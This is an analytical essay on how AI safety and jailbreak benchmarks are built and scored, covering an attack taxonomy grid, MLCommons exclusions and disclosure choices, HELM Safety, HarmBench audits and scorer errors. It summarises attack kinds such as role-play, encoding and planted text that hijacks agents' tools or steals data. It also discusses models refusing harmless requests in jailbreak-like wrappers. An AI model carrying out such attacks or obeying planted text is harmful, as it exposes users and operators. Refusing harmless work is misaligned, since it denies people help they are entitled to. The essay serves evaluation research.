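Iyer and colleagues looked for untested combinations across a whole field. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers published since 2023, and sorted the attacks into 507 types. The team added 106 of these types, which no paper in the collection mentioned, from other security writing or its own reasoning. They placed each type in a grid of four targets by six techniques. The target is what the attacker wants, and the technique is defined by which defence the attack bypasses.

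| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Planted text | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | *compound* | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | *gap* |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | *compound* | *gap* | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | *gap* | 4 | 7 |

Five of the 24 cells have no attack types. Iyer and colleagues call three of them gaps in the literature, because a single technique could achieve the goal but no attack in their collection was classified that way. The other two need compound attacks, which get past two defences at once. For example, a document that causes a model to write harmful content has to make the model treat planted text as reliable and also overcome its safety training.

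Two of the three gaps come from how Iyer and colleagues classified the attacks. They acknowledge that their collection includes images and videos that make a model produce far too much text, but they had put these under neighbouring cells. They also left the cell for stealing private information through planted text blank, although their own audit lists two benchmarks that test it. One of these, InjecAgent, combines 32 data-stealing attacks with 17 user tasks. The third gap is control of an agent's tools through the model's internals, which requires unusual access to a working agent.

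Iyer and colleagues also checked which cells the main benchmarks cover. HarmBench covers four, all in the row for harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, cover the same two cells, planted text used to control tools and planted text used to steal information. HarmBench shares no cells with either of them, but the team writes incorrectly that none of the three benchmarks overlap. Together, the three cover 6 of the 24 cells, or only 4 if a cell needs more than a handful of methods to count. Adding three more benchmarks filled no new cells.

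Those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types, because benchmarks and researchers have concentrated on the same areas. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, arguing that the number of known attacks reflects researchers' interest more than danger. The disruption row would also need new measurements. One published attack makes models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, and that response would be scored as safe if the test checked only for harmful text.

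The 25% figure is a poor measure of how many harm types have been tested, because the rows are attackers' targets rather than kinds of harm. The first row includes any attack that succeeds when the model writes something harmful, whether the text is a scam, a slur or instructions for a weapon. That row holds 377 of the 507 types. The audit counts HarmBench as covering persuasion there, but doesn't record whether anyone tried persuasion on every harm. Dividing the row into the 12 MLCommons hazards would give 72 cells, and the audit doesn't show how many of them are empty.

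A single classification error can also make an empty cell look occupied, though a few errors hardly affect a cell with 125 types. Two experts checked 200 of the language model's classifications and judged 92% correct (95% interval 87.4% to 95.0%). When they independently classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86.1% of the time. A second language model chose the same cell as the first for 80.5% of the 200. The first model was least accurate on attacks that extract information (11 of 15 correct), and two of the five empty cells are in the row for private information.

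*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar audit of benchmarks for prompt injection. It classifies attacks by nine properties with two categories each, which gives 144 pairwise combinations (36 pairs of properties, with four combinations per pair). Together, the benchmarks cover the individual properties well but leave many of the combinations untested. Combining several narrow benchmarks therefore doesn't produce a crossed design. Filling some of the gaps would also require new test environments, for instance for attacks that modify the agent itself.

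### Exclusions from the October benchmark

The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 has no results for some combinations, for several reasons. Maple and colleagues left out Specialized Advice because they considered it not worth testing, although a tester could easily put a medical question into role-play and check whether the usual disclaimer disappears. Version 0.5 included this hazard, so its overall average covers one more hazard than the October 2026 average.

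The team also dropped one of its 12 attacks because of the problem with the scorer. This removed the whole "Content Framing & Deception" attack category for all 11 hazards, and the scorer's failure is not evidence of how well the attack worked.

A reader can still work out how much the missing attack could matter. The unsafe-response rate over the other 11 attacks was 18.65%. If all 12 had equal weight, the overall rate would be:

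overall rate = (11 × 18.65% + rate for the missing attack) ÷ 12

This gives an overall rate of 17.1% if the missing attack never worked and 25.4% if it always did. The resilience gap would then be between 6.0 and 14.3 points, compared with the published 7.57. If the attack worked 35.7% of the time, as role-play did, the overall rate would be about 20% and the gap about 9 points. The 9-point estimate is a guess, but the 6.0 to 14.3 range holds however the attack performed.

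When a prompt fails, the team replaces it with one from another attack in the same category. Each category therefore has a full set of prompts, which makes it harder to see that some combinations of seed and attack are missing. If an attack relies on a language model to rewrite requests, that model may refuse to rewrite the worst ones, so the most serious hazards would have the most substitutes. Outsiders can't check this because the team doesn't publish which attack it used on which seed.

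The benchmark also lost two language models before testing, when the hosting company changed its catalogue. The loss was unrelated to safety, but it may still have biased the average gap. The team aimed for five models in each size class and ended with three small and five large, so the missing two were probably small. Small models had a mean gap of about 21 points, and large ones about zero. Two more small models with the same mean gap would have raised the overall gap from 7.57 to about 10 points.

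### Results that MLCommons withholds

Eight models, 11 hazards and 7 attack categories make 616 combinations. MLCommons publishes averages for each model, each hazard and each attack category, about two dozen figures. It withholds each model's results by hazard and by attack category, along with the attack prompts, the code and the scorer's configuration.

Maple and colleagues argue that a table of each model's weaknesses would help developers fix them but would also help attackers choose which model to use and how to approach it. Developers can't recall open-weight models to repair them, and MLCommons couldn't take back the table once it was published. The team therefore treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It considered how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content has a lawful use, and whether attackers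 mainly lack information or materials.

This reasoning led the team to different plans for the two hazards it examined most closely. For indiscriminate weapons, where a lack of specialist knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, and the team expects to publish them in future.

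The immediate obstacle is accuracy. MLCommons adopted a member organisation's proposal to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and version 1.0 can't provide good ones. It has only 24 seeds for each hazard, and its scorer makes too many mistakes and gives only a yes-or-no verdict, without a measure of confidence. A margin based on sampling alone would make the results look more certain than they are.

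This is a good reason not to publish a ranking of named models on child exploitation. It is a weaker reason to withhold everything else, because MLCommons did publish pooled rates from the same scorer and seeds. A mistake about a named company's product does more damage than a mistake about an average, but a table of hazards by attack categories, pooled over all the models, would name no company. It would have 77 cells, and if the team ran every attack on every seed, each cell would contain at least 192 responses, as many as are behind each published plain rate. The disclosure policy gives no specific reason for leaving this table out, although its position on weapons might rule out the weapons row.

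The published averages are consistent with very different results for individual models. Plain requests involving violent crimes produced three unsafe responses. All three could have come from one model, giving it a rate of 12.5%, or three models could have produced one each. Under attack, the pooled rate for violent crimes was 16.67%. That figure alone does not rule out one model failing every time while the other seven averaged less than 5%.

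Outsiders also cannot investigate some of the benchmark's strangest results. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than in plain form. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood the prompts or recognised the jailbreaks, or that the scorer may have misread the answers. Results by attack category would help to distinguish these explanations. For example, misunderstanding would be more likely if the improvement came almost entirely from encoded prompts than if it also came from role-play.

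MLCommons lets authorised auditors and researchers examine the prompts, responses, human annotations and scores it keeps for each model. This could work well, since an auditor could confirm a disputed result without publishing the prompts. So far, the access has included a member organisation's review of how the team implemented the attacks. That is useful, but the public would have more reason to trust the results if an organisation outside MLCommons reviewed both the implementation and the results.

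The results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* hid the models' names, but version 1.0 gives an overall grade and resilience gap for each named model.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. These include harms for which MLCommons is most reluctant to compare models. The ranking shows buyers and regulators which safeguards are weakest, but it also helps attackers decide where to start. The leaderboard leaves out hate, self-harm and non-violent crime.

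### Averages over an incomplete grid

Evaluators usually rank language systems by their average score, but *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) notes that scores for whole tasks are increasingly missing, often because the tests cost too much. If one model lacks a score on a hard test, its average covers an easier set of tests than its competitors' do.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, which are software that organises how a model works on a task. The first scaffold lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, the second has another copy of the model criticise its answer, and the third splits the question into parts and combines the answers. Each model took four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The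 study combines models, scaffolds and benchmarks rather than harms and elicitation methods, but missing combinations raise the same problem.

The full design had 96 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of the responses. The largest excluded group was 2,000 sycophancy responses for which the provider had served Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Excluding them was clearly right, but it left Gemini 3 Pro with no sycophancy results.

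Gemini did not take the sycophancy benchmark, which was by far the hardest, with only 33.8% of direct responses resisting the user's opinion. On the three benchmarks that both models took, Claude Opus 4.6 has a safety rate of about 94% without a scaffold, about four points above Gemini's 89.6%. Opus's overall rate is lower than Gemini's, at 85.2%, because it includes 500 sycophancy questions, on which Opus scored 49%.

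Other exclusions depended on how the models behaved. Gringras dropped 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit on output length, but kept unreadable multiple-choice answers and counted them as unsafe. For Gemini, the tool-using scaffold lowered the multiple-choice score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded. Someone deploying the model may reasonably count an unreadable answer as a failure, whereas someone studying its values may prefer to leave it out.

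Gringras also estimated how reliable a single average safety score would be. The generalizability coefficient, G, compares lasting differences between models with differences that come from the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks:

G = variance between models ÷ (variance between models + error variance of their averages)

G ranges from 0, where the averages reflect no lasting differences between models, to 1, where they reflect only those differences. The estimate changed considerably depending on how the exclusions and the gap were handled.

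| Data used | G | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without Gemini | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| All responses, before any exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| All valid cells, using a method that allows gaps | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The estimate of 0.00 includes responses from the wrong model, so it shows the effect of a mistake more than a reasonable alternative. The other three estimates are defensible but measure slightly different things. Removing sycophancy makes the average more reliable partly because scaffolds changed different models in opposite directions on that benchmark. The higher figure is therefore little reassurance to a developer who cares about sycophancy.

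The intervals are so wide that the differences between the estimates may not mean much. With only five or six models, even a complete grid would have left a lot of uncertainty. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using one average score to decide whether to deploy a model, which seems right under any of the four estimates.

### When a statistical model can fill a gap

A tester can estimate a missing cell from the rest of the grid if the combination makes sense and the harm and the method have each been tested in other combinations. The simplest approach is to assume that a method has the same effect for every harm. Testers can check this assumption by hiding a measured result, predicting it from the other cells, and comparing the two.

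Gringras's sycophancy results are suitable for such a check. Llama 4 resisted the user's opinion in 11.0% of direct responses. Adding the average change in the other four models under each scaffold gives a prediction for Llama 4:

| Scaffold | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with tools | 11.5% | 10.8% |
| Criticism by a second copy | 12.6% | 15.6% |
| Splitting the question | 6.9% | 29.8% |

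The first two predictions are good enough for many purposes. The third is off by 23 points and in the wrong direction, because splitting the question made Llama 4 less sycophantic but Opus much more sycophantic. A tester who had checked only the first two scaffolds would have trusted the method too much.

More flexible statistical models can capture some interactions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores in a table of language models and benchmarks that was only 23.3% full. It finds that the table is effectively rank-2, meaning two numbers for each language model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of the pattern. A rank-2 model includes the additive assumption as a special case but also allows a benchmark to affect some language models more than others.

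Even so, the existing scores aren't a random sample of the table. Popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, whereas the standard mathematical guarantees for this kind of prediction assume that every cell is equally likely to have a score. This problem may be worse in safety tests. If testers withhold the most dangerous results, a statistical model is fitted mainly to milder harms, and its predictions for weapons are reliable only if AI models treat weapons much like everything else. The October benchmark gives reason to doubt that they do, since attacks raised the rate for weapons by 14 points and the rate for privacy by only 3.

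A missing row or column is harder to estimate than a single missing cell. The framing attack that MLCommons dropped has no usable result for any hazard, so its average strength can't be estimated from the grid. An estimate would have to come from another benchmark or from an assumption that the attack resembles role-play. If only its result for defamation were missing, the results for the other ten hazards would show whether the attack was generally strong or weak.

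A predicted rate should be labelled as predicted, and its margin of error should allow for interactions as well as chance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* offers its predictions only as a rough guide to where a model would score, so that a practitioner can decide whether to run the test. A tester could use predictions the same way in a safety grid, by first testing the blank cells where the predicted rate is high or very uncertain.

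## What a single score hides about where safeguards fail

A developer with a rate for every cell of a grid can use the pattern of failures to decide what to repair. An average of the same cells gives the size of the problem but not its location. In this invented grid, the average unsafe-response rate is about 19%:

| | Plain | Role-play | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2% | 21% | 3% |
| Harassment | 3% | 22% | 28% |
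| Defamation | 24% | 41% | 25% |

The model has three weaknesses. It complies with many defamation requests however the user asks, so the defamation row is bad. Role-play adds 17 to 19 points for every harm, so the role-play column is bad. French adds 25 points for harassment but only one each for fraud and defamation, so harassment is the only bad cell it creates.

The column averages wrongly suggest a general weakness in French, which averages 18.7%, against 9.7% for plain requests. The highest rate in the grid, 41% for defamation under role-play, isn't a specific gap, because defamation's plain rate and role-play's usual increase are enough to explain it.

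### What to repair

Poor results for one harm across different elicitation methods suggest that the model doesn't recognise the harm, or that its developer never trained it to refuse such requests. The obvious fix is to train it on more examples of requests for that harm, phrased in several ways.

But a high rate is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, compared matched harmful and harmless requests and found that models' internal states still differed between the two when role-play had stopped the models from refusing. A tester could check for this by asking the model whether each request is harmful. If it calls the defamation requests harmful but fulfils them in another conversation, teaching it what defamation is may not help much.

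A row can also have bad results because the developer allows what the benchmark forbids. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmBench* that different developers may want to prevent different behaviours. When that is the cause, the developer has to make a policy decision before there is anything to train.

If one method succeeds across many kinds of harmful request, that suggests it defeats refusal in general, and the usual fix is to train the model on requests that use the method. Mazeika and colleagues did this with an automated attack that kept producing new prompts against a small model during its training. The attack then succeeded against that model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant models they tested. The training also helped against every other attack, but less against those that worked differently. Training against one method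 may therefore leave a model fairly vulnerable to others.

Training against a method can also teach a model to refuse anything that resembles it. To prevent this, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) includes harmless requests rewritten in the style of attacks in its training data. A developer who trains a model to resist role-play attacks should check that it will still play a harmless character.

A single bad cell may reflect a gap in the training data, or it may be due to chance. If the harassment examples are all in English, for instance, the developer can easily add French ones. But suppose a tester sends one model 24 requests in each of 121 cells (11 harms times 11 attacks), and the true unsafe-response rate is 10% everywhere. On average, about three cells will still have a measured rate of 25% or more. The tester should rerun any suspicious cell with new seed requests before the developer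 adds training data to fix it.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

A single score also requires a decision about how much each cell counts, and this can determine which of two systems looks safer. Here are invented unsafe-response rates for systems X and Y:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm A, plain | 1% | 5% |
| Harm A, role-play | 25% | 8% |
| Harm B, plain | 10% | 14% |
| Harm B, role-play | 12% | 17% |

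Suppose a test consists of 45% plain A requests, 45% plain B requests and 10% B requests in role-play. The scores are:

X = 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 + 0.10 × 12 = 6.15%

Y = 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 14 + 0.10 × 17 = 10.25%

X looks much safer on the first test, but that test gave no weight to A under role-play, the only cell in which X is worse. If all four cells count equally, X scores 12% and Y scores 11%, so Y is slightly safer.

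Equal weighting is also a choice that affects which system wins. If the other three cells share the remaining weight equally, Y wins when A under role-play counts for more than about 20% of the score, and X wins otherwise. Equal weighting gives that cell 25%, so Y wins.

The right weights depend on the purpose of the test. For a company whose customers nearly all ask plainly, X would produce less harmful content. A determined attacker will look for the weakest cell, where the failure rate is 25% for X and 17% for Y, so a company worried about such attackers should prefer Y. If A is weapons and B is insults, failures on A should probably count for more than failures on B. Whoever publishes the score has to choose the weights and should declare them, preferably before seeing the results. Publishing the cell rates as well would let readers apply their own weights.

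The same thing happens with real models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, scored nine models on HarmBench requests in plain form and again under one automated attack. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Four of the nine models were:

| Model | Plain score (rank) | Score under attack (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 (1st) | 0.879 (1st) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 (3rd) | 0.602 (6th) |
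| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 (4th) | 0.765 (2nd) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 (6th) | 0.630 (3rd) |

The attack lowered scores by about 26% on average, but by only 10% for GPT-4o mini and by 33% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo therefore scores higher than GPT-4o mini on a test with few attacked requests, but lower once attacked requests make up more than about 23% of the total. Under attack, the models ranked third to sixth are within 0.03 of each other, so GPT-4 Turbo's exact rank there means little, but it scores well below GPT-4o mini. Ford and colleagues found a similar swap between English and Spanish.

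### One name for two measurements

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a testing framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. On its safety leaderboard, HELM Safety, a model's overall score is the plain average of its scores on five benchmarks, including HarmBench.

Kaiyom and colleagues write that they chose HarmBench for the HELM leaderboard to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work. However, the leaderboard sends each request directly, according to the *HarmBench* data page from AIMS, a Stanford group that studies AI measurement. The HELM version therefore covers only one of the 16 methods that Mazeika and colleagues used in their original text-only tests.

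The scoring methods also differ. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier to judge most responses and used a separate text-matching program to check for copyrighted material, while HELM averages ratings from two general-purpose language models. A model can therefore have two quite different HarmBench scores that are both correct. Anyone who reads a high HELM score as resistance to jailbreaks is probably overestimating the model, since even the single attack in the nine-model comparison lowered every score.

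HELM also changed the conditions of two other benchmarks. It runs SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The original test used two system-prompt conditions, according to the page on AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* data. HELM also takes prompts from a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a model, and sends the same fixed list to every new model, according to the page on AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* data. These prompts don't adapt to the new model's replies, as a person attacking it would.

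These are reasonable ways to test 81 models cheaply under the same conditions, but the scores need labels stating those conditions. HELM may not get a redesign, since Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page gives June 1, 2026 as the start of its maintenance mode.

### What the audit of HarmBench found

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues published an audit of HELM Safety that used methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring traits with tests. They asked whether the scores measure a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks could plausibly measure that tendency.

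Stewart and colleagues found that three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with almost every model passing almost every item. Their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench. A saturated benchmark may still identify a very weak model, but it does little to separate the others. It still counts for a fifth of the overall score, the same as HarmBench, so a 10-point gain on HarmBench adds only 2 points overall.

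A single score also weights each category by its number of items, which a reader may not notice. On HarmBench, a model would lose 25 points for failing all 100 copyright requests but about 6 for failing all 25 harassment requests. Few people would choose those weights for a general measure of safety.

Stewart and colleagues then used item response models, which estimate how hard each test item is and how able each test-taker is. If HarmBench measured one trait, a single ability for each language model should predict its passes and failures about as well as several abilities could. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best version with one ability had a log-loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the version with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items. This means the typical probability given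 to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%.

Copyright was the most distinct of the three. Ability on standard items correlated at 0.79 with ability on contextual items, but ability on copyright items correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mainly on whether the model memorised it. If so, a good copyright score may just mean that the model hasn't memorised the text, and more refusal training wouldn't be the right fix for a bad score. Mazeika and colleagues had already found more copyright failures in the largest models and offered a similar explanation.

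After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one (0.278 against 0.293), so those items don't fully explain the advantage. The result is consistent with resistance to plain requests and resistance to requests within a scenario being separate traits. It could also reflect differences in what is requested, because the contextual and standard items contain different requests.

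A single score is still useful for rough predictions. AIMS fitted a simple model to the same HELM data, with one ability for each language model and one difficulty for each item. Given one pass and one failure from the hidden responses, the fitted model assigned the pass the higher probability 92% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from the difficulty estimates, because some items are hard for all language models. The HarmBench score therefore shows fairly well which models fail more often, but little about what they fail on.

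The audit also shows how a combined score can distort comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, they found 13 items that one company's models still passed more often. Only 1 remained when they matched the models separately on ability to refuse standard, contextual and copyright requests. Most of the apparent differences may therefore have come from combining the three kinds of request. However, the separate ability estimates come from the same items, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the companies. The audit also covered only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones.

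### Models that did better under attack

A good score can also hide a model's failure to understand the question. This may have happened with Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, the three models with negative resilience gaps in the October MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from their data.

A small negative gap could easily be due to chance, as could GPT-OSS 120B's positive gap of 3.3 points. Each model's plain rate comes from 264 responses, so a rate of 11% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, even if all the responses are independent.

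Another possibility is that the models didn't understand the attacked prompts. *SoK* (2025), a survey that also tested many attacks under the same conditions, measured attack suppression, the share of prompts that got an unsafe response in plain form but a safe one under attack. It averaged 20.3% for five open-weight models, most of them small, and 4.2% for six models run on companies' servers. The share that changed from safe to unsafe was about 21% in both groups. Attacks lowered the unsafe-response rate of one small model, Ministral-8B, from 55.2% to 24.8%. The survey also gives examples of models that answered a plain request but couldn't read the rewritten one. The team had chosen half its prompts because models often answered them unsafely in plain form, which left plenty of room for suppression.

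Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the three MLCommons models. If it were the main cause, the smaller models should have had the negative gaps, but their average gap was large and positive. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that stronger models lose less performance under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on harmless test questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. However, MLCommons tested different models, and an average can hide a few attacks that still confuse a strong model.

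The scorer could also be at fault. If a model encodes its harmful answer, a scorer that fails to decode the answer will label it safe. The MLCommons scorer makes enough mistakes for this to be a serious possibility.

Finally, the models may have refused because they recognised the wrapper (the role-play, code or other material around the request). Maple and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Because a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

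### Harmless requests in the same wrapper

A tester can separate most of these explanations by putting a harmless request in the same wrapper. The results to expect are:

| Explanation | Harmless request in the wrapper | Harmful request in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| The model misunderstood the prompt | Wrong or irrelevant answer | Wrong or irrelevant answer |
| The model refused the wrapper | Refusal | Refusal |
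| The model refused the harm | Correct answer | Refusal |
| The scorer failed | Correct answer | Harmful answer labelled safe |

The last two explanations predict the same result for the harmless request, so telling them apart also requires reading a sample of the harmful responses. The tester should run the control for each attack separately, because a model might misinterpret one attack and refuse another whatever it requests.

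*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) includes a harmless question in two forms. The plain version asks how to get to the point in business meetings. The other puts the same question to a famous intergalactic negotiator whose meetings seem to last for aeons. If a model gives ordinary advice about meetings in both cases, it can process the story, and the story alone doesn't make it refuse. If it then refuses a harmful request in the same story, the harm is probably the reason.

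*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) used harmless questions as a control to measure how much jailbreaks damage a model's abilities. The team put 171 multiple-choice exam questions through the same transformations as its harmful requests and sent them to GPT-4o. It reasoned that the model would be willing to answer harmless questions in any form, so a lower score must mean that the transformation had made the model less capable. But the score would also fall if the model refused questions because of the transformation. Testers should therefore count refusals and wrong answers separately.

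The team also tried the opposite approach, sending harmful requests with the attacks applied to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin had no refusals for the attacks to overcome, so its results show how much each attack damages the answers. They don't show whether another model, such as Kimi K2.6, understood the prompts.

Harmless requests should be close to the harmful ones in subject, form and difficulty. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless partner for each harmful request, on the same topic and with the same type of output. For "Write a five-star review of a restaurant I have never visited", a suitable partner would be a request for a five-star review of a restaurant where the user ate last night, with a few details of the meal. A multiple-choice exam question is a worse match, because choosing an answer is easier than writing a review. Difficulty matters because, in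 tests by Zhu and colleagues, attacks did more damage to tasks that need reasoning than to those that need only recall.

The control would add about 9% to the number of responses needed for a benchmark like the one from MLCommons. Sending 24 harmless requests plainly and under each of 11 attacks takes 288 responses per model, compared with 3,168 for all 264 seeds.

If the control shows that a model refuses the wrapper, the user still doesn't get the harmful content. But this protection depends on the model recognising the method, so a new attack may get past it. It also blocks some honest requests, and how many depends on the method, since few people need to write to a chatbot in cipher but many want help with fiction. Maple and colleagues expect that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features will do little damage to useful work, and say they may test such refusals separately in future.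 For role-play, at least, they should measure the damage before relying on that expectation.

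## When the scorer creates the pattern

Every rate in a grid depends on the scorer's verdicts. If the scorer makes more mistakes in some cells than in others, harm and method can seem to interact even when the model treats every combination alike.

A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of unsafe responses that it passes as safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe responses that it flags as unsafe. Together with the model's true unsafe-response rate, they determine the reported rate:

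reported rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of fraud requests and 10% of hate requests, whether the requests are plain or use role-play. The scorer catches every unsafe response and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, except for hate under role-play, where it wrongly flags 30% because villains in stories sound hateful even when they say nothing usable. The reported rate is then 37% for hate under role-play and 14.5% for the other three combinations. The scorer's errors alone create an apparent interaction of 22.5 points between the type of harm and the elicitation method.

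A scorer can create an interaction even when its mistakes depend only on the harm and aren't concentrated in one cell. Suppose role-play raises the true rate of unsafe responses from 10% to 50% for both fraud and hate. The scorer makes no mistakes on fraud, but on hate it misses 20% of unsafe responses and flags 20% of safe ones, whatever the method. The reported rate then rises by 40 points for fraud but only 24 for hate, from 26% to 50%. The scorer's mistakes have created an interaction of 16 points.

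If the scorer's error rates are the same in every cell, they can create an interaction on the log-odds scale but not in percentage points, where they shrink all differences by the same proportion. Suppose an attack multiplies the true odds by five for every harm, and the scorer always flags 5% of safe responses. The reported odds then rise by a factor of 4.6 for a harm with a true starting rate of 30%, but only 2.2 for one that starts at 2%. False alarms therefore hide the attack's effect most for the harms where the model was safest.

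### Evidence that error rates vary

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their scorer against human labels on 600 responses. The scorer missed 11.4% of harmful responses about cyberattacks (95% interval 5.0% to 24.0%) and 33.3% of those about biology (22.7% to 45.9%). If half the responses in each domain were harmful, those misses alone would make a model look 11 points safer on biology than on cyberattacks. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal in a domain only if it works on more than 75% of requests. If the scorer missed a third of successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

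The human labels had mistakes too. Reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the scorer and the human labeler disagreed, and they sided with the scorer on 18. They didn't recheck the responses on which the two agreed, so the review could only raise the scorer's measured accuracy.

A scorer's mistakes can also depend on a response's style. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge models by changing the tone around an unchanged reply. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but one judge's verdict often flipped on disinformation and never on malware.

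*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy depends on the combination of attack and model. One judge correctly scored 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures are low partly because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and the comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. An ordinary test includes many obvious refusals, which are easier to score. Even so, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team adjusted for false alarms.

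High overall accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied whether pressure from a user makes models assert facts about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The scorer agreed with a reference judge on 92% of 288 responses, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the user phrased the question. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure seemed to increase false assertions by 9.3 points when the scorer labeled the responses. With the reference judge's labels, the increase was 2.3 points and could have been zero. The reference judge was itself a language model, and with only 48 responses per condition, the differences in false-alarm rates could be due to chance. The drop from 9.3 to 2.3 is better evidence because both figures come from the same responses.

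### Five benchmarks with their scorers swapped

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired the prompts from each of five benchmarks with the scorers from all five, making 25 combinations. They collected one response to each prompt from each of 13 open models and ran every response through all five scorers, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts comes from the scoring.

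The differences were very large. These are the unsafe-response rates for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer taken from | What it looks for | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial help that breaks a written policy | about 29% |
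| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

Most of this is disagreement about what counts as unsafe, so calling four of the five scorers wrong would be misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the criteria for a successful attack from the judge that applies them, often imperfectly. Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing well. If one scorer checks for any answer and another checks for harmful details, their rates don't measure the same thing, however accurate each scorer is by its own standard.

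Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much each model's unsafe-response rate varied when they changed the scorer but kept the prompts fixed, and the reverse. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. Scorers mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, but the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05), so they call the comparison suggestive. The result also depends on which five benchmarks they chose. It is still good evidence that changing the scorer can matter about as much as changing the prompts.

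The scorers differed most on answers that were neither clear refusals nor clear help. For example, a model might explain in general terms how data breaches expose private information, or decline to take a side on a political question and then discuss it at length. Some elicitation methods, such as fiction, probably produce more of these mixed answers than plain requests do. If so, two scorers could give a model similar rates on plain requests but different resilience gaps.

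### Do benchmarks agree about the same harm?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether a harm category means the same thing on different benchmarks. They used the multitrait-multimethod approach, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Here the "traits" are harm types and the "methods" are benchmarks, not elicitation methods such as role-play.

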